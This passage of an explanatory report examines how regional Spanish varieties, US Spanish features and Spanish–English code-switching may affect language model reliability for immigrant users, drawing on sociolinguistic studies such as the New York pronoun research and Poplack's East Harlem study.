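# How US Spanish and Spanish–English code-switching affect the reliability of language models for immigrant users

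## Which users and which comparisons are at issue?

Chatbots are programs that answer written questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, accept questions in Spanish as well as English, and they also accept the kinds of Spanish that people in the United States actually write, some of it with English mixed in. Whether the answers are equally good is a separate matter. Take a permanent resident whose green card, the document that proves permanent residence, is about to expire. She has applied for a new card, and while she waits for it her driver's license comes up for renewal. She might ask a chatbot what to do in any of four ways:

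| Wording | The question |
|---|---|
| English | How do I renew my driver's license while my green card renewal is pending? |
| Standard Spanish | ¿Cómo renuevo mi licencia de conducir mientras está en trámite la renovación de mi tarjeta de residente permanente? |
| Regional variety (Mexican) | ¿Cómo le hago para renovar mi licencia de manejar mientras me renuevan la mica? |
| Mixed Spanish and English | ¿Cómo renuevo mi driver's license mientras está pending la renovación de mi green card? |

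Standard Spanish is the edited written Spanish of schools, news media and official translation, and it has several national norms. A regional variety, or dialect, is the Spanish of a country or region, with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. For instance, "mica" is an everyday word for the green card among Mexican immigrants. US Spanish, the Spanish spoken and written in the United States, draws on several regional varieties and reflects long contact with English. Code-switching is the use of two languages in one conversation or sentence.

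### Three comparisons

A study can compare the English wording with the standard Spanish one, a regional wording such as the Mexican one with the standard Spanish one, or the mixed wording with a wording in a single language. Unfortunately, published work often combines these comparisons under a label such as "multilingual performance", even though a result on one is very little evidence about the other two.

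Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The language gap is the difference between a model's scores on the same questions in two languages or varieties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right in English and 85 in standard Spanish. That five-point gap doesn't show how it would do on the Mexican wordings. It might get 85 again, or it might get 70 if it takes "mica" to mean the mineral or a sheet of clear plastic.

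Results for the mixed wordings are even harder to predict. They could be worse than for either language alone, because the grammar of the sentence comes from one language and its key nouns from the other. They could also be better than for standard Spanish, because "driver's license" and "green card" are the terms American agencies use in English, so the model doesn't have to match a Spanish name to them. If the mixed score is 87, a researcher who uses English as the baseline will report a loss of three points, and one who uses standard Spanish will report a gain of two. Both would be right, so a claim that "mixing hurts" means little unless it specifies the baseline.

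Real messages also tend to differ from their English versions in several ways at once. *¿Cómo le hago para renovar mi driver's license mientras me renuevan la mica?* is in Spanish, uses regional wording, and mixes in English. If a chatbot fails on it but succeeds on the English version, any one of those properties or a combination of them could be the cause. A researcher can find out which only by changing one property at a time.

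It is also not always obvious which text counts as mixed. *Es oficial* (Schefer, 2026), a news article in the US edition of the Argentine newspaper *El Cronista*, explains how to renew a green card. Its headline uses the English term, as "la Green Card", but the article is otherwise ordinary edited Spanish. Linguists would probably call the term a borrowing, a word that speakers have taken into their own language and that people use even if they do not speak the other one. A test that counted every sentence containing an English word as code-switched would include a good deal of standard Spanish.

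A chatbot answering a mixed question has to choose a language for its reply, a difficulty that the other wordings mostly lack. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations with speakers of Papiamentu/o, a Caribbean creole, states that current models infer the expected language unreliably from mixed input, so it did not leave the choice to the chatbot. The way a reply mixes languages also matters to the user. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people worked through a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They enjoyed the task less and did worse at it when the chatbot's mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork" (the Spanish word for fork is masculine). The experiment varied the chatbot's writing, not the users', so it bears on whether users can follow an answer but does not show whether mixed questions get worse answers.

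### What counts as a reliable answer

Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on very large collections of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model builds a reply from these predictions, piece by piece. Its reliability is how often its answers are correct, current and complete enough to act on.

The green card question shows why all three conditions are included. Part of the answer comes from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the federal agency that issues green cards. When someone applies to renew a green card on Form I-90, USCIS sends a receipt that extends the old card's validity. In January 2021 USCIS (2021) set that extension at 12 months. The agency later raised it to 24, and in September 2024 USCIS (2024) raised it to 36. An answer that gives 24 months is outdated, and someone who relies on it may think her card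 is no longer valid when it still is.

A wrong answer is one that was never true of the user's case. In November 2026, *Estados Unidos cambia las reglas para renovar permisos de trabajo* (Grados, 2026) reported the end of a protection that had let some immigrants keep working while USCIS processed their applications. The change concerns work permits. A chatbot that applied it to green cards, which are different documents under a different rule, would be giving a wrong answer even though it was drawing on recent news.

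Web search is supposed to help with outdated answers. A language model alone relies on training text that stops at some date. A chatbot with web search also runs a query and adds some of the resulting pages to the model's input, so its answer depends on how accurate and current those pages are. HSToday's *USCIS Extends Green Card Validity Extension to 24 Months* was still online in January 2026, more than a year after the extension had gone up to 36 months. The article dates the change to "Sept. 26" without a year, and the header above it displayed the current day, January 19, 2026. A system that mistook the header date for the article's date would present the old rule as current. The language of the question may also matter, since a question in Spanish can lead the search to different pages than a question in English would.

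An incomplete answer contains nothing false but leaves out something the person needs. Here that is very often the state, because states issue driver's licenses and their requirements differ:

- The Texas Department of Public Safety's *U.S. Citizenship or Lawful Presence Requirement* makes renewal depend on verified lawful presence, and encourages people to apply at least thirty days before the license expires because the federal check takes time.
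- Staff guidance from the Iowa DOT, the state's transportation department, has a procedure for customers who bring an expired immigration document or a USCIS notice. It runs through SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status.
- The New Hampshire DMV's *Non-US Citizen Renewing a Driver License or Non-Driver Identification* asks for a "valid" permanent resident card, so an applicant there has to know that the federal receipt can keep an expired card valid.
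- The Maine Secretary of State lists several accepted proofs, among them a foreign passport with a temporary I-551 stamp (I-551 is the form number of the green card).

In any language, a chatbot that explains the federal receipt perfectly but never asks where the user lives has therefore provided about half of what the user needs.

Completeness is hard to measure, and a longer answer is not necessarily more complete. *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs* (2024) describes a small test in Canada in which its researchers told ChatGPT that they were new immigrants who wanted to open a bank account. The English answer had 10 steps and the French answer had 8, which they interpreted as a disparity in performance. It may be one, but the two missing steps matter only if the newcomer needed them, and with only one pair of answers, the difference could be ordinary variation between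 replies rather than an effect of language.

Developers and outside evaluators also run safety testing, meaning checks before or after a model's release for harmful, misleading or unequal behavior. Some tests look for harmful content, such as abuse or help with a weapon. Others check whether the model gives dependable answers in settings where errors can do serious harm, such as medicine, law or immigration. A polite reply that wrongly tells a permanent resident her receipt is good for 24 months would pass a check for harmful content. A test for dependable answers would catch the error only if it included her question in the kind of Spanish she writes.

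### Who is asking

The U.S. Census Bureau's *National Hispanic Heritage Month* (2026) puts the Hispanic population at 70.1 million on July 1, 2025, or 21% of the country. That figure includes Hispanic people who don't speak Spanish. According to USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, which draws on the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, 44.9 million people aged five or older spoke Spanish at home in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey, 75% of Latinos said they could carry on a conversation in Spanish pretty well or very well. Nearly all Latinos born abroad say they speak it well, but the ability declines with each generation after immigration, according to the California-Mexico Studies Center's copy of *Latinos’ Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language*, a Pew report.

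Most Hispanic people in the United States are not immigrants. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about U.S. Latinos* (2022, updated 2025) reports that 22.7 million were immigrants in 2024, a record number but 33% of the group. Pew counts people from Puerto Rico as US-born. A family that moves from San Juan to Orlando may need a Florida license and want to ask about it in Spanish, but the move involves no immigration papers.

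Many immigrants do not speak Spanish. Of the 74.2 million people who used a language other than English at home in 2025, about 29 million used a language other than Spanish, most often Chinese (3.8 million) or Tagalog (2.0 million). Not all of them are immigrants, so the figure gives only a rough idea of the scale. The Spanish share has been fairly steady. For 2017 to 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau found that about 61% of those who spoke another language spoke Spanish. Research on Spanish speakers does not readily apply to someone who asks in Vietnamese.

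Users who are proficient in English can ask again in English when a Spanish question goes badly. In 2024, 71% of Latinos aged five or older were proficient, which Pew Research Center defines as speaking only English at home or speaking it at least "very well". *English proficiency of Hispanic population in the U.S., 2021*, also from Pew, reports that 91% of those born in the United States were proficient that year, compared with 38% of those born abroad. If the 2021 rate still roughly holds for the 22.7 million Latino immigrants of 2024, about 14 million of them are not proficient in English. A gap in model reliability between Spanish and English would matter most for this group.

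Spanish-speaking users in the US speak different varieties of Spanish. People of Mexican origin made up 57% of the Hispanic population in 2024, and 74% in the Los Angeles area, so a test on Mexican Spanish would represent a large share of users there. It would represent a much smaller share in New York, where Dominicans and Puerto Ricans are the largest groups, or in Miami, where about 40% of Latinos are of Cuban origin. The mix is also changing. The number of people of Venezuelan origin more than doubled between 2019 and 2024.

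Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 49% of Hispanic adults use chatbots at least sometimes and 26% use them daily, nearly the same as for adults overall (49% and 24%). It also found that 41% of Hispanic adults use chatbots to search for information and 23% to get medical advice. The published breakdown treats Hispanic adults as one group, so the share of recent immigrants who speak mainly Spanish and use chatbots could be well above or below 49%.

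It would help to know which language these users type in, but a search in December 2026 found no figure for Spanish speakers in the United States. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users worldwide write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish. But it assigns each user only the language with the largest share of their messages, so a person who mixes Spanish and English would be counted under just one. *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's regularly updated usage page, breaks use down by topic, age, region and type of first name, but not by language. *AI Among Hispanics*, Parra's analysis of market research surveys, classifies Hispanic respondents as bilingual (38%), English-dominant (34%) or Spanish-dominant (28%), but doesn't report which language they use with a chatbot. It would be a weak guide to immigrants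 anyway, because only 14% of the sample were first-generation immigrants, less than half their share of the Hispanic population.

There is only indirect evidence of how common mixing is, and it concerns speech. Axios' *Gen Z Latinos embrace "Spanglish"* (2023) reports a survey by the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and a marketing agency in which about 20% of Gen Z Latinos said they were most comfortable speaking Spanglish, a popular name for mixed Spanish and English, most of the time, compared with 5% of baby boomers. However, people may not type to a chatbot the way they speak. Some bilingual speakers may switch to English for chatbots, in which case those who keep using Spanish will tend to be the ones whose English is weakest.

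## How does the Spanish spoken in the United States differ from standard Spanish?

Immigrants bring the Spanish of the places where they grew up, and it changes as they and their children live among English speakers and Spanish speakers from other countries. Someone who arrived from El Salvador last year and someone who grew up in Los Angeles may both differ from standard written Spanish, often in different ways. A chatbot could work well for one and badly for the other.

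### What immigrants bring

The oldest Spanish in the United States came with colonial settlement. According to the research review *Estados Unidos y su dimensión lingüística* (Betti, 2015), it survives in southern Arizona, New Mexico, southern Colorado, Texas and Louisiana, where it keeps some archaic features but is dying out. Nearly all other Spanish speakers in the country use varieties that arrived with later migration. Mexican Spanish predominates in the Southwest, though California also has many Central Americans. Caribbean varieties are strongest in the Northeast and Florida. South American varieties are also well represented in New York, which had about 167,000 residents of Ecuadorian origin and 95,000 of Colombian origin in 2010, according to *Contact and coherence* (Erker and Otheguy, 2015).

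Varieties of US Spanish are becoming less tied to particular regions. In *Debates en torno al español en los EE. UU*, by Varra, Otheguy and Hernández (2019), the linguist Ricardo Otheguy notes that Mexicans and Central Americans now live all over the country, and that Cubans, Dominicans and Puerto Ricans have moved west. He also stresses that the sounds, words and grammar of everyday US Spanish are mostly very close to those of the speakers' countries of origin.

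Some of the differences between those countries are only in pronunciation. Mexicans tend to pronounce the *s* at the end of a syllable clearly, as in *viernes* (Friday), while Caribbean speakers often weaken it to an *h* or drop it. This has little effect on typing, since a Dominican who says "vierne" will normally still write *viernes*. It could matter when people dictate their questions, because a program then has to convert their speech into text.

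Other regional differences do show up in writing. The word for a bus is *autobús* in much of the Spanish-speaking world and *guagua* in the Caribbean. Caribbean speakers also often put the subject before the verb in a question, as in *¿Cómo tú estás?* for *¿Cómo estás tú?* (How are you?). Many Central Americans address one person as *vos* rather than *tú*, and *vos* has its own verb forms. A Salvadoran might ask a chatbot *¿Me podés decir...?* where a Mexican would write *¿Me puedes decir...?* (Can you tell me...?). None of these differences comes from English, and *vos* is standard in Argentina.

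### What develops in the United States

According to Otheguy, 46% of the people who report speaking Spanish at home are immigrants and 54% are US-born citizens. Most bilingual children get their primary schooling in English, and many, especially the US-born children of immigrants, have little contact with written Spanish. Under these conditions, people use more words and phrases modeled on English and may never learn the spelling rules taught in schools in Mexico or Colombia.

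The questions and statements in this table are invented, but the features they show are common. The pronoun and *vos* examples could equally come from someone who had just arrived in the United States.

| Feature | Example | Standard Spanish alternative | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing | Le debo dos meses al lánlor | Le debo dos meses al casero | I owe the landlord two months |
| Calque | Nunca me llamaron para atrás | Nunca me devolvieron la llamada | They never called me back |
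| English-like meaning | ¿Dónde entrego la aplicación? | ¿Dónde entrego la solicitud? | Where do I hand in the application? |
| *Vos* | ¿Me podés decir qué llevar? | ¿Me puedes decir qué llevar? | Can you tell me what to bring? |
| Subject pronouns | Yo creo que yo necesito una cita | Creo que necesito una cita | I think I need an appointment |
| Missing accents | Mi hijo nacio aqui | Mi hijo nació aquí | My son was born here |

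Otheguy points out that a tenant who pays rent to a *lánlor* may well not know the English word "landlord". So a recent arrival who speaks no English can still type words of English origin, and researchers can't infer from such words that the writer is bilingual. Speakers also adapt borrowings to Spanish grammar, as with *taipiar* (to type) and *lonchera* (lunch box).

Spelling is a problem because many of these words are used mainly in speech. Even in published essays by Varra and colleagues, who are linguists, the borrowed word for "high school" appears once as *jáiscul* and once as *jai-eskul*. A user might type either of those, another spelling, or simply "high school".

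A calque copies the meaning or structure of an English expression using Spanish words. The best-known example is *llamar para atrás*, or *llamar patrás*, which copies "to call back" but literally means "to call backward". *Calificar para* (to qualify for) is more relevant to public services, and a speaker elsewhere might say *ser elegible* instead. Most readers could work out *calificar para* from context, but *llamar para atrás* is harder for someone who knows no English.

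Existing Spanish words that have taken on an English-like meaning are probably the hardest cases for a chatbot. In standard Spanish, *aplicar* means to apply something, such as a cream or a rule, while *solicitar* means to apply for a benefit. Many people in the United States use *aplicar* for both. Likewise, *aplicación* can mean an application form, but it is also the ordinary word for a phone app. If someone writes *no me deja mandar la aplicación* (it won't let me send the application), the problem could be with a form or an app, and the spelling doesn't show whether the word has its US meaning.

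At a 2017 Harvard roundtable, published in *U.S. Spanish in the Spotlight* (Covarrubias, Dumitrescu et al., 2018), the linguist Domnita Dumitrescu listed *aplicar*, *aplicación*, *calificar para* and *green card* among expressions that most Hispanics in the United States use, whatever their class or education. She wanted dictionaries to label them as US usage, since some can confuse speakers from elsewhere. The Spanish academies' dictionary had already accepted one such usage, *billón*, which means a thousand million in the United States and a million million in other Spanish-speaking countries.

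US Spanish also differs in grammar. Standard Spanish normally puts *a* before a direct object that refers to a specific person, as in *veo a la doctora el martes* (I'm seeing the doctor on Tuesday), but some speakers in the United States leave it out. Some also say *ojalá que viene* instead of *ojalá que venga* (I hope he comes), using the ordinary verb form where standard Spanish requires the subjunctive, a form used for wishes, doubts and the like. These differences would all appear in a typed question, though they rarely change its meaning.

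People everywhere leave out accents when they type quickly, and an English keyboard makes accents awkward to type, so missing accents are not evidence of contact with English. They are usually harmless, but Spanish verbs often rely on the accent to distinguish "I" from "he" or "she". *Ya aplicó para la ciudadanía* means that someone else has already applied for citizenship, while *ya aplico* means "I'm applying now". Typed without accents, both become *ya aplico para la ciudadania*. A subject pronoun or a name would show who is meant, but Spanish lets the writer omit it. The accent also separates *vos llenás* from *tú llenas* (both "you fill in"), so dropping it can hide which variety of Spanish the writer uses.

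The influence of English on US Spanish is easy to exaggerate. Rachel Varra, writing in the same collection as Otheguy, cites her own counts of New York speech, in which borrowings from English average about 3% of the different words people use and less than 1% of all the words they say. The share may well be higher in a question about a US form or office, because the procedures have English names. Still, a realistic test question in US Spanish would be mostly ordinary Spanish, with one or two of these features.

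### Subject pronouns in New York

The most thorough evidence on Spanish in a US city concerns how often speakers use subject pronouns. *Canto* and *yo canto* both mean "I sing", because the verb ending already identifies the subject. English speakers nearly always include the pronoun. If contact with English affects this part of Spanish, Spanish speakers who have spent longer in an English-speaking city should use more pronouns.

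Otheguy and Ana Celia Zentella tested this in their book *Spanish in New York* (2012). According to a review by Velázquez (2012), they and a team of graduate students carried out more than 300 interviews between 2000 and 2005. They kept 140 of the speakers, aged 15 to 80, with roots in six countries or territories. Of these, 81% came from Latin America and 19% were raised in New York from birth. The analysis covered more than 60,000 verbs, all in contexts where the speaker could have used or omitted a pronoun.

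The pronoun rate is the percentage of those verbs that have a pronoun. For example, a 24-year-old woman from Barranquilla, Colombia, used 375 such verbs, 71 of them with a pronoun, a rate of 19%. In *Social class and gender impacting change in bilingual settings*, Shin and Otheguy (2013) used the same recordings to compare newcomers with everyone else, whom they call New Yorkers. The newcomers had arrived in the city at 17 or older and had spent at most five years there.

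| Origin | Newcomers' pronoun rate | New Yorkers' pronoun rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 25% | 36% | +11 |
| Cuba | 33% | 40% | +7 |
| Puerto Rico | 35% | 40% | +5 |
| Mexico | 19% | 23% | +4 |
| Ecuador | 27% | 29% | +2 |
| Dominican Republic | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| All speakers | 30% | 35% | +5 |

Five of the six groups moved in the direction expected from English influence, and the overall rise is statistically significant. The results for individual groups are much less certain, since each has only six to eight newcomers and only the Colombian increase is significant by the usual standard.

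Pronoun use varies more between speakers of different origins than between newcomers and New Yorkers. Dominican newcomers used pronouns more than twice as often as Mexican newcomers, and New Yorkers of Mexican origin still used far fewer than newly arrived Dominicans. According to the review, origin had the most influence on pronoun use, followed by contact with English and then contact with other varieties of Spanish. This is a reason to sample users by region of origin, as well as by time in the country, when testing a chatbot on "US Spanish".

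The New Yorkers in the table are a mixed group that includes immigrants who came as adults and stayed more than five years. *A multilevel statistical analysis of changes in language use* analyzes 51,478 verbs from immigrants alone. Those who had arrived between the ages of four and 14 used more pronouns than those who had arrived as young adults or later. Within each group, those who had lived in New York longer also used more pronouns. The change therefore begins among immigrants, before their US-born children add to it.

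### Simplification, English, or other Spanish speakers?

English is the most obvious possible cause of the rising rates of pronoun use, but in New York, contact with other Spanish speakers may also contribute. Most Latinos in the city have Caribbean roots, and Caribbean speakers use a lot of pronouns, so a Colombian who moves there hears more of them in Spanish as well as in English. When speakers of different varieties adapt to one another, regional differences shrink, a process linguists call dialect leveling.

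Leveling certainly happens. In a smaller study of 20 of the New York interviews, Erker and Otheguy found a 19-point gap between newcomers from the Caribbean (37%) and those from the Latin American mainland (18%). Among long-time residents, the gap was nine points (33% and 24%) and no longer statistically significant. They found the same narrowing in the pronunciation of final *s*. Otheguy describes a similar process in Houston, where Central Americans who say *vos* live among Mexicans who say *tú*, and *tú* is becoming more common. In Chicago families with one Mexican and one Puerto Rican parent, the children's Spanish tends to be closer to the mother's.

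But leveling alone should lower Caribbean speakers' pronoun use toward mainland rates. In the full set of interviews, Cuban and Puerto Rican New Yorkers used more pronouns than Cuban and Puerto Rican newcomers, which is hard to explain without the influence of English. The 20-speaker study does show a fall among Caribbean speakers, but it has only five speakers in each group. Leveling and English are probably both at work. Both would raise pronoun use among mainland speakers, while among Caribbean speakers leveling would partly offset the increase from English. This fits Shin and Otheguy's observation that the increase is somewhat greater among mainlanders.

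Neither account easily explains the Dominicans. Shin and Otheguy tentatively suggest that pronoun use has a ceiling, because pronouns help listeners keep track of who is doing what and may stop being useful if speakers put them nearly everywhere. They also offer an economic explanation. Colombians and Cubans, the most affluent of the six groups, changed the most, while Dominicans, among the poorest, did not change at all. Shin and Otheguy argue that people in poorer communities have denser social networks, which preserve older habits. These explanations are difficult to tell apart because there are only six groups and the Dominicans started with the highest rate of pronoun use. Under either explanation, the pattern fits poorly with the popular belief that Anglicized Spanish is the speech of the poor.

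A third explanation is simplification. The classic work is Carmen Silva-Corvalán's *Language Contact and Change* (1994), which compared Mexican immigrants in Los Angeles with Mexican Americans who had grown up there and with the next generation. The later groups used fewer verb tenses and moods. Silva-Corvalán argues that bilinguals make two languages easier to manage by dropping distinctions they can do without. Contact with English speeds up this process, but speakers do not simply copy English grammar into Spanish.

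Later work on the New York recordings found that use of the subjunctive has declined across generations there too. To combine the explanations, Erker and Otheguy propose that Spanish drifts toward English mainly in features that listeners hardly notice, such as pronoun rates, because this saves bilinguals effort with little social penalty. Features that people notice, such as a dropped *s*, are less predictable. Otheguy and Zentella accept that New Yorkers with high pronoun rates may have a simplified grammar, but they insist that it is as complete as any other and reject the idea that these speakers have failed to learn Spanish properly.

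Linguists also disagree about whether these features make up a distinct US variety. At the Harvard roundtable, Silva-Corvalán said she hears what she would call US Spanish in second-generation Los Angeles speakers, her Group 2. She didn't count her own Spanish as an example, despite her many years in the country, and she wasn't sure the same would hold in other states. Andrew Lynch, a sociolinguist whom Betti quotes, doubts that such a variety can stabilize, because immigrants' grandchildren generally don't speak Spanish. Lipski argues in *The evolving interface of U. S. Spanish* that stable contact varieties have already emerged. Lynch's picture of imported varieties is the better guide to the Spanish in a recent immigrant's question to a chatbot, while Lipski's would better fit someone who had arrived as a small child.

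### The argument over "Spanglish"

Zentella (2023), in *Linguistic Intolerance*, traces the word "Spanglish" to a Puerto Rican newspaper article of 1948, "Teoría del Espanglish" by Salvador Tió. Linguists agree that the speech usually called Spanglish follows rules, but they disagree about whether to use the name. Two of the main figures on opposite sides of that debate co-wrote the New York study.

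Otheguy and Nancy Stern want to drop the term "Spanglish". According to Casielles-Suárez (2017), they argue that Spanish in the United States is "not centrally characterized by structural mixing with English", so a name that suggests a hybrid is inaccurate. They prefer "Spanish in the United States" or simply "Spanish". Every Spanish-speaking country has local words that puzzle outsiders. A visitor to Mexico has to learn *zacate* (grass), which comes from the indigenous language Nahuatl, just as a visitor to New York has to learn *lonch* (lunch). They also consider the name harmful because it implies that bilinguals speak something less than Spanish, when they could claim the status of a world language.

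Zentella defends the name "Spanglish," which she sees as expressing an identity: "we speak both because we are both." She defines Spanglish as an informal style that bilinguals use with each other, made up of borrowings, calques and switches between the languages. The term "popular Spanish in the United States," in her view, hides both the skill Spanglish involves and the prejudice its speakers face. She adds that not everyone who speaks popular US Spanish speaks Spanglish, and that those who do can also speak Spanish to people who know only Spanish.

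In 2010 she and Adam Schwartz had their students interview 115 Latinos across the country about the label "Spanglish", and 71% approved of it while 25% were against it. Approval was 83% among those who said they spoke Spanglish and 42% among the rest. The students chose interviewees who were easy to reach, and nearly three-quarters of them identified as Spanglish speakers, so the 71% can't be generalized to all Latinos. Otheguy maintains that people seldom use the word spontaneously, which could also be true, since people may accept a label they rarely use.

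Varra sides with Zentella because linguistic criteria can't decide what counts as a language. Hindi and Urdu have separate names although their speakers can understand each other, while "Arabic" covers some varieties whose speakers can't. She would let speakers name what they speak. That seems right for identity, but it doesn't tell anyone what a test contains. Under Zentella's definition, a set of "Spanglish" questions might consist of borrowings that monolingual immigrants use every day, calques, or sentences that change language halfway through.

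Many supposed examples of Spanglish are folklore. A stock example is *vacunar la carpeta*, supposedly "to vacuum the carpet", which in standard Spanish would mean "to vaccinate the folder". Silva-Corvalán told the roundtable that she had never heard anyone say it. Zentella reports that 80 self-described Spanglish speakers had heard or used only 16% of the 2,073 entries in a published Spanglish dictionary. A benchmark based on such lists would test models on many expressions that speakers rarely use.

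### Which kinds of Spanish people look down on

Some of these varieties carry a stigma, even among people who teach the language. George and Hoffman-González (2023), in *Regional variety preferences by teachers in USA*, asked 63 Spanish teachers in the United States which varieties they preferred and which they disliked. Their preferences were spread fairly evenly over Mexican and Central American, Peninsular (from Spain), Argentine and Uruguayan, and Colombian Spanish. Their dislikes were much more concentrated, with Caribbean Spanish receiving 23 of the 42 mentions, followed by Peninsular Spanish with eight.

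The most common reason teachers gave for disliking a variety was trouble understanding it, and several complained of speed or dropped sounds. Since 49 of the 63 teachers had learned Spanish as a second language, some of this dislike may reflect lack of practice rather than contempt. These complaints also concern speech more than writing. Only one teacher, a Californian, named US Latino Spanish as a variety they disliked, calling many of its speakers uneducated and many of their words unintelligible. The others may not have held it in high regard either, since George and Hoffman-González suggest that many teachers may not think of it as a variety at all.

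A later survey, *¿Error o variante?* (González Gómez, 2025), asked 41 teachers of Latin American origin who worked in the United States whether they would accept each of ten expressions in a student's writing. A majority accepted only two, *ordenar* for ordering food or goods (35 teachers) and *aplicar* (25). Sixteen accepted *rentar* (to rent), 12 *lonche*, eight *cash* and two *llamar patrás*. The teachers had grown up speaking Spanish, so unfamiliarity with the language can't explain their answers. After a training session on language contact, their written reflections were markedly more favorable to mixing Spanish and English, though the teachers may partly have been telling the trainer what she hoped to hear.

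In the same survey, 70% of the teachers said they had at least sometimes replaced regional features of their own Spanish with more widely accepted ones in class. Most had rarely or never felt pressure from their schools to do so. Immigrants may do something similar when they type to a chatbot, particularly if they think of it as an official or educated reader. If so, chatbots would receive less regional and US Spanish than recordings of people talking at home suggest.

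## How and when do bilingual speakers switch languages?

Linguists who record bilingual conversation find that people switch often in some situations and hardly at all in others, and that they avoid switching at certain points in a sentence. Deuchar (2025), who collected recordings in Miami with colleagues, applies the term code-switching to writing as well as speech. A chatbot user might switch in at least four ways, shown here with invented examples:

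| Kind of switch | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Between sentences | Ya mandé la solicitud. How long does it take? | I already sent the application. How long does it take? |
| Tag | Ya mandé la solicitud, you know | I already sent the application, you know |
| Within a sentence | Ya mandé la solicitud but they never answered | I already sent the application but they never answered |
| Single inserted word | Ya mandé el form | I already sent the form |

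Adding a tag such as "you know" takes very little English, because a tag can go almost anywhere without affecting the rest of the sentence. Switching between sentences takes enough English to form a complete sentence. Switching within a sentence is usually harder still, because the Spanish and English parts have to fit together grammatically. Linguists disagree most about the use of a single English word in a Spanish sentence, though it looks like the simplest case.

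### When is one word a switch?

An English word in a Spanish sentence may be a brief switch into English or a borrowing that is already part of the speaker's Spanish. Poplack (1980) used pronunciation as one of the tests for telling them apart in *Sometimes I'll start a sentence in Spanish Y TERMINO EN ESPAÑOL*, a study of Puerto Ricans in New York. *Leo un magazine* ("I read a magazine") counted as a switch if the speaker pronounced *magazine* the English way and as ordinary Spanish if she pronounced it the Spanish way, a difference that doesn't show in typed text.

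Word endings are a more useful clue to a word's language in written text. In *es posible que te mogueen* ("they might mug you"), the verb comes from English "mug" but has a Spanish ending and Spanish sounds, so Poplack counted it as Spanish. Sankoff and Poplack treat *flipeando* ("flipping") the same way. They contrast it with "run-eando", an English-sounding verb with a Spanish ending, which speakers do not seem to produce.

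Poplack later stopped using pronunciation to separate switches from borrowings. In *The second decade (1973–1983)* (Poplack, 2013), she writes that pronunciation varies too much for this, and that her 1980 study wrongly classified many single words as switches. Later research on tens of thousands of examples found that most language mixing consists of single words, and that nearly all of these take on the grammar of the surrounding language immediately, even when they are not established loanwords. She calls such one-off cases nonce borrowings.

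*Re-evaluating the Word Token for Bilingual Speech Processing* (Pattichis, LaCasse and Torres Cacoullos, 2026) cites an example from New Mexico, *unos desks muy grandes* ("some very big desks"), in which the adjective follows the noun, as in Spanish. *Desks* is therefore a borrowing by Poplack's grammatical test, but probably not by the more familiar test of whether people who speak no English also use the word. *Lánlor* ("landlord"), which even tenants who speak only Spanish use, passes both tests.

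Some linguists also object that integration is gradual. A new word may follow Spanish word order at once but take on subtler features of Spanish only as it becomes more common. A typed question often contains no evidence of whether a word has been integrated. For example, *¿Dónde renuevo mi license?* has no adjective to show whether *license* follows Spanish word order, and *mi* has the same form before masculine and feminine nouns.

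### Twenty speakers in East Harlem

Poplack's 1980 study used 66 hours of recordings of 20 people connected with one block of 102nd Street in East Harlem, where about 95% of residents were Puerto Rican. Her colleague Pedro Pedraza, a member of the Puerto Rican community, recorded the speakers at domino games and gossip sessions as well as in interviews. Eleven described themselves as mainly Spanish speakers and nine as bilingual. All but two had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

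The recordings contained 1,835 switches. Less than 1% of them broke the word-order rules of either language, mostly by putting an adjective on the wrong side of a noun. One speaker said *pechos flat* ("flat chests"), which follows Spanish order but not English, and another said "a lotta *blanquito* friends" (*blanquito* is roughly "whitey"), which does the reverse. People usually weren't searching for a word either, since 96% of the switches began without a hesitation or false start.

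Poplack found that less fluent speakers avoided the difficult switches rather than making more errors. Switches within a sentence, including single nouns, made up 53% of the bilinguals' switches but 31% of those by the mainly Spanish-speaking group. The share was 59% among people who had learned English in early childhood and 30% among those who had learned it after age 13. Many of the less fluent speakers switched mostly by adding English tags to Spanish sentences. Of the 412 tags in the recordings, 403 were in English.

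Poplack concluded that switching within a sentence is a sign of skill in both languages, contrary to the common view that people do it because they speak neither well. A chatbot benchmark made up of sentences that switch back and forth between Spanish and English therefore mainly represents fluent bilinguals, who could ask again in English if the first answer was poor. An immigrant who arrived as an adult and knows little English is more likely to write Spanish with an occasional English word.

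The study's evidence on differences between speakers is weaker than its evidence on grammar. Two of the 20 speakers, Sally and Lola, both in the bilingual group, produced 663 of the 1,835 switches (36%). Poplack's statistical tests count each switch as separate evidence, which makes the group differences look more certain than they would if each person counted once. Still, most of the individual results also show the link between fluency and switching within sentences.

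### Where a switch can fall

To explain why so few switches were ungrammatical, Poplack proposed the equivalence constraint. It holds that people tend to switch at points where the word order on both sides is acceptable in both languages. She illustrated it with two invented sentences that an earlier researcher, Gingras, had shown to Mexican American bilinguals:

- *Tell Larry que se calle la boca* ("Tell Larry to shut his mouth"). The switch comes before a complete Spanish clause, and 94% of those asked found it acceptable.
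- *El man que came ayer wants John comprar a car nuevo* (roughly, "The man who was here yesterday wants John to buy a new car"). All 26 rejected it.

The second sentence has many more switches, but Poplack argues that their number is not the main problem. "Wants John to buy" is an English construction that Spanish lacks, so *comprar* cannot fit into it. "A car *nuevo*" pairs an English noun with a Spanish adjective, and the two languages order nouns and adjectives differently.

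In Carol Myers-Scotton's 1993 matrix language frame model, one language, the matrix language, provides the grammatical frame of a clause, and the other, the embedded language, provides words or phrases that fit into it (summarized in Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, *Lost in the Mix*, 2025). In the invented sentence *Tengo que renovar mi license vencida* ("I have to renew my expired license"), the frame is Spanish, so the adjective comes after the noun. *Tengo que renovar mi vencida license* is unlikely because it puts a Spanish adjective in the English position inside a Spanish frame.

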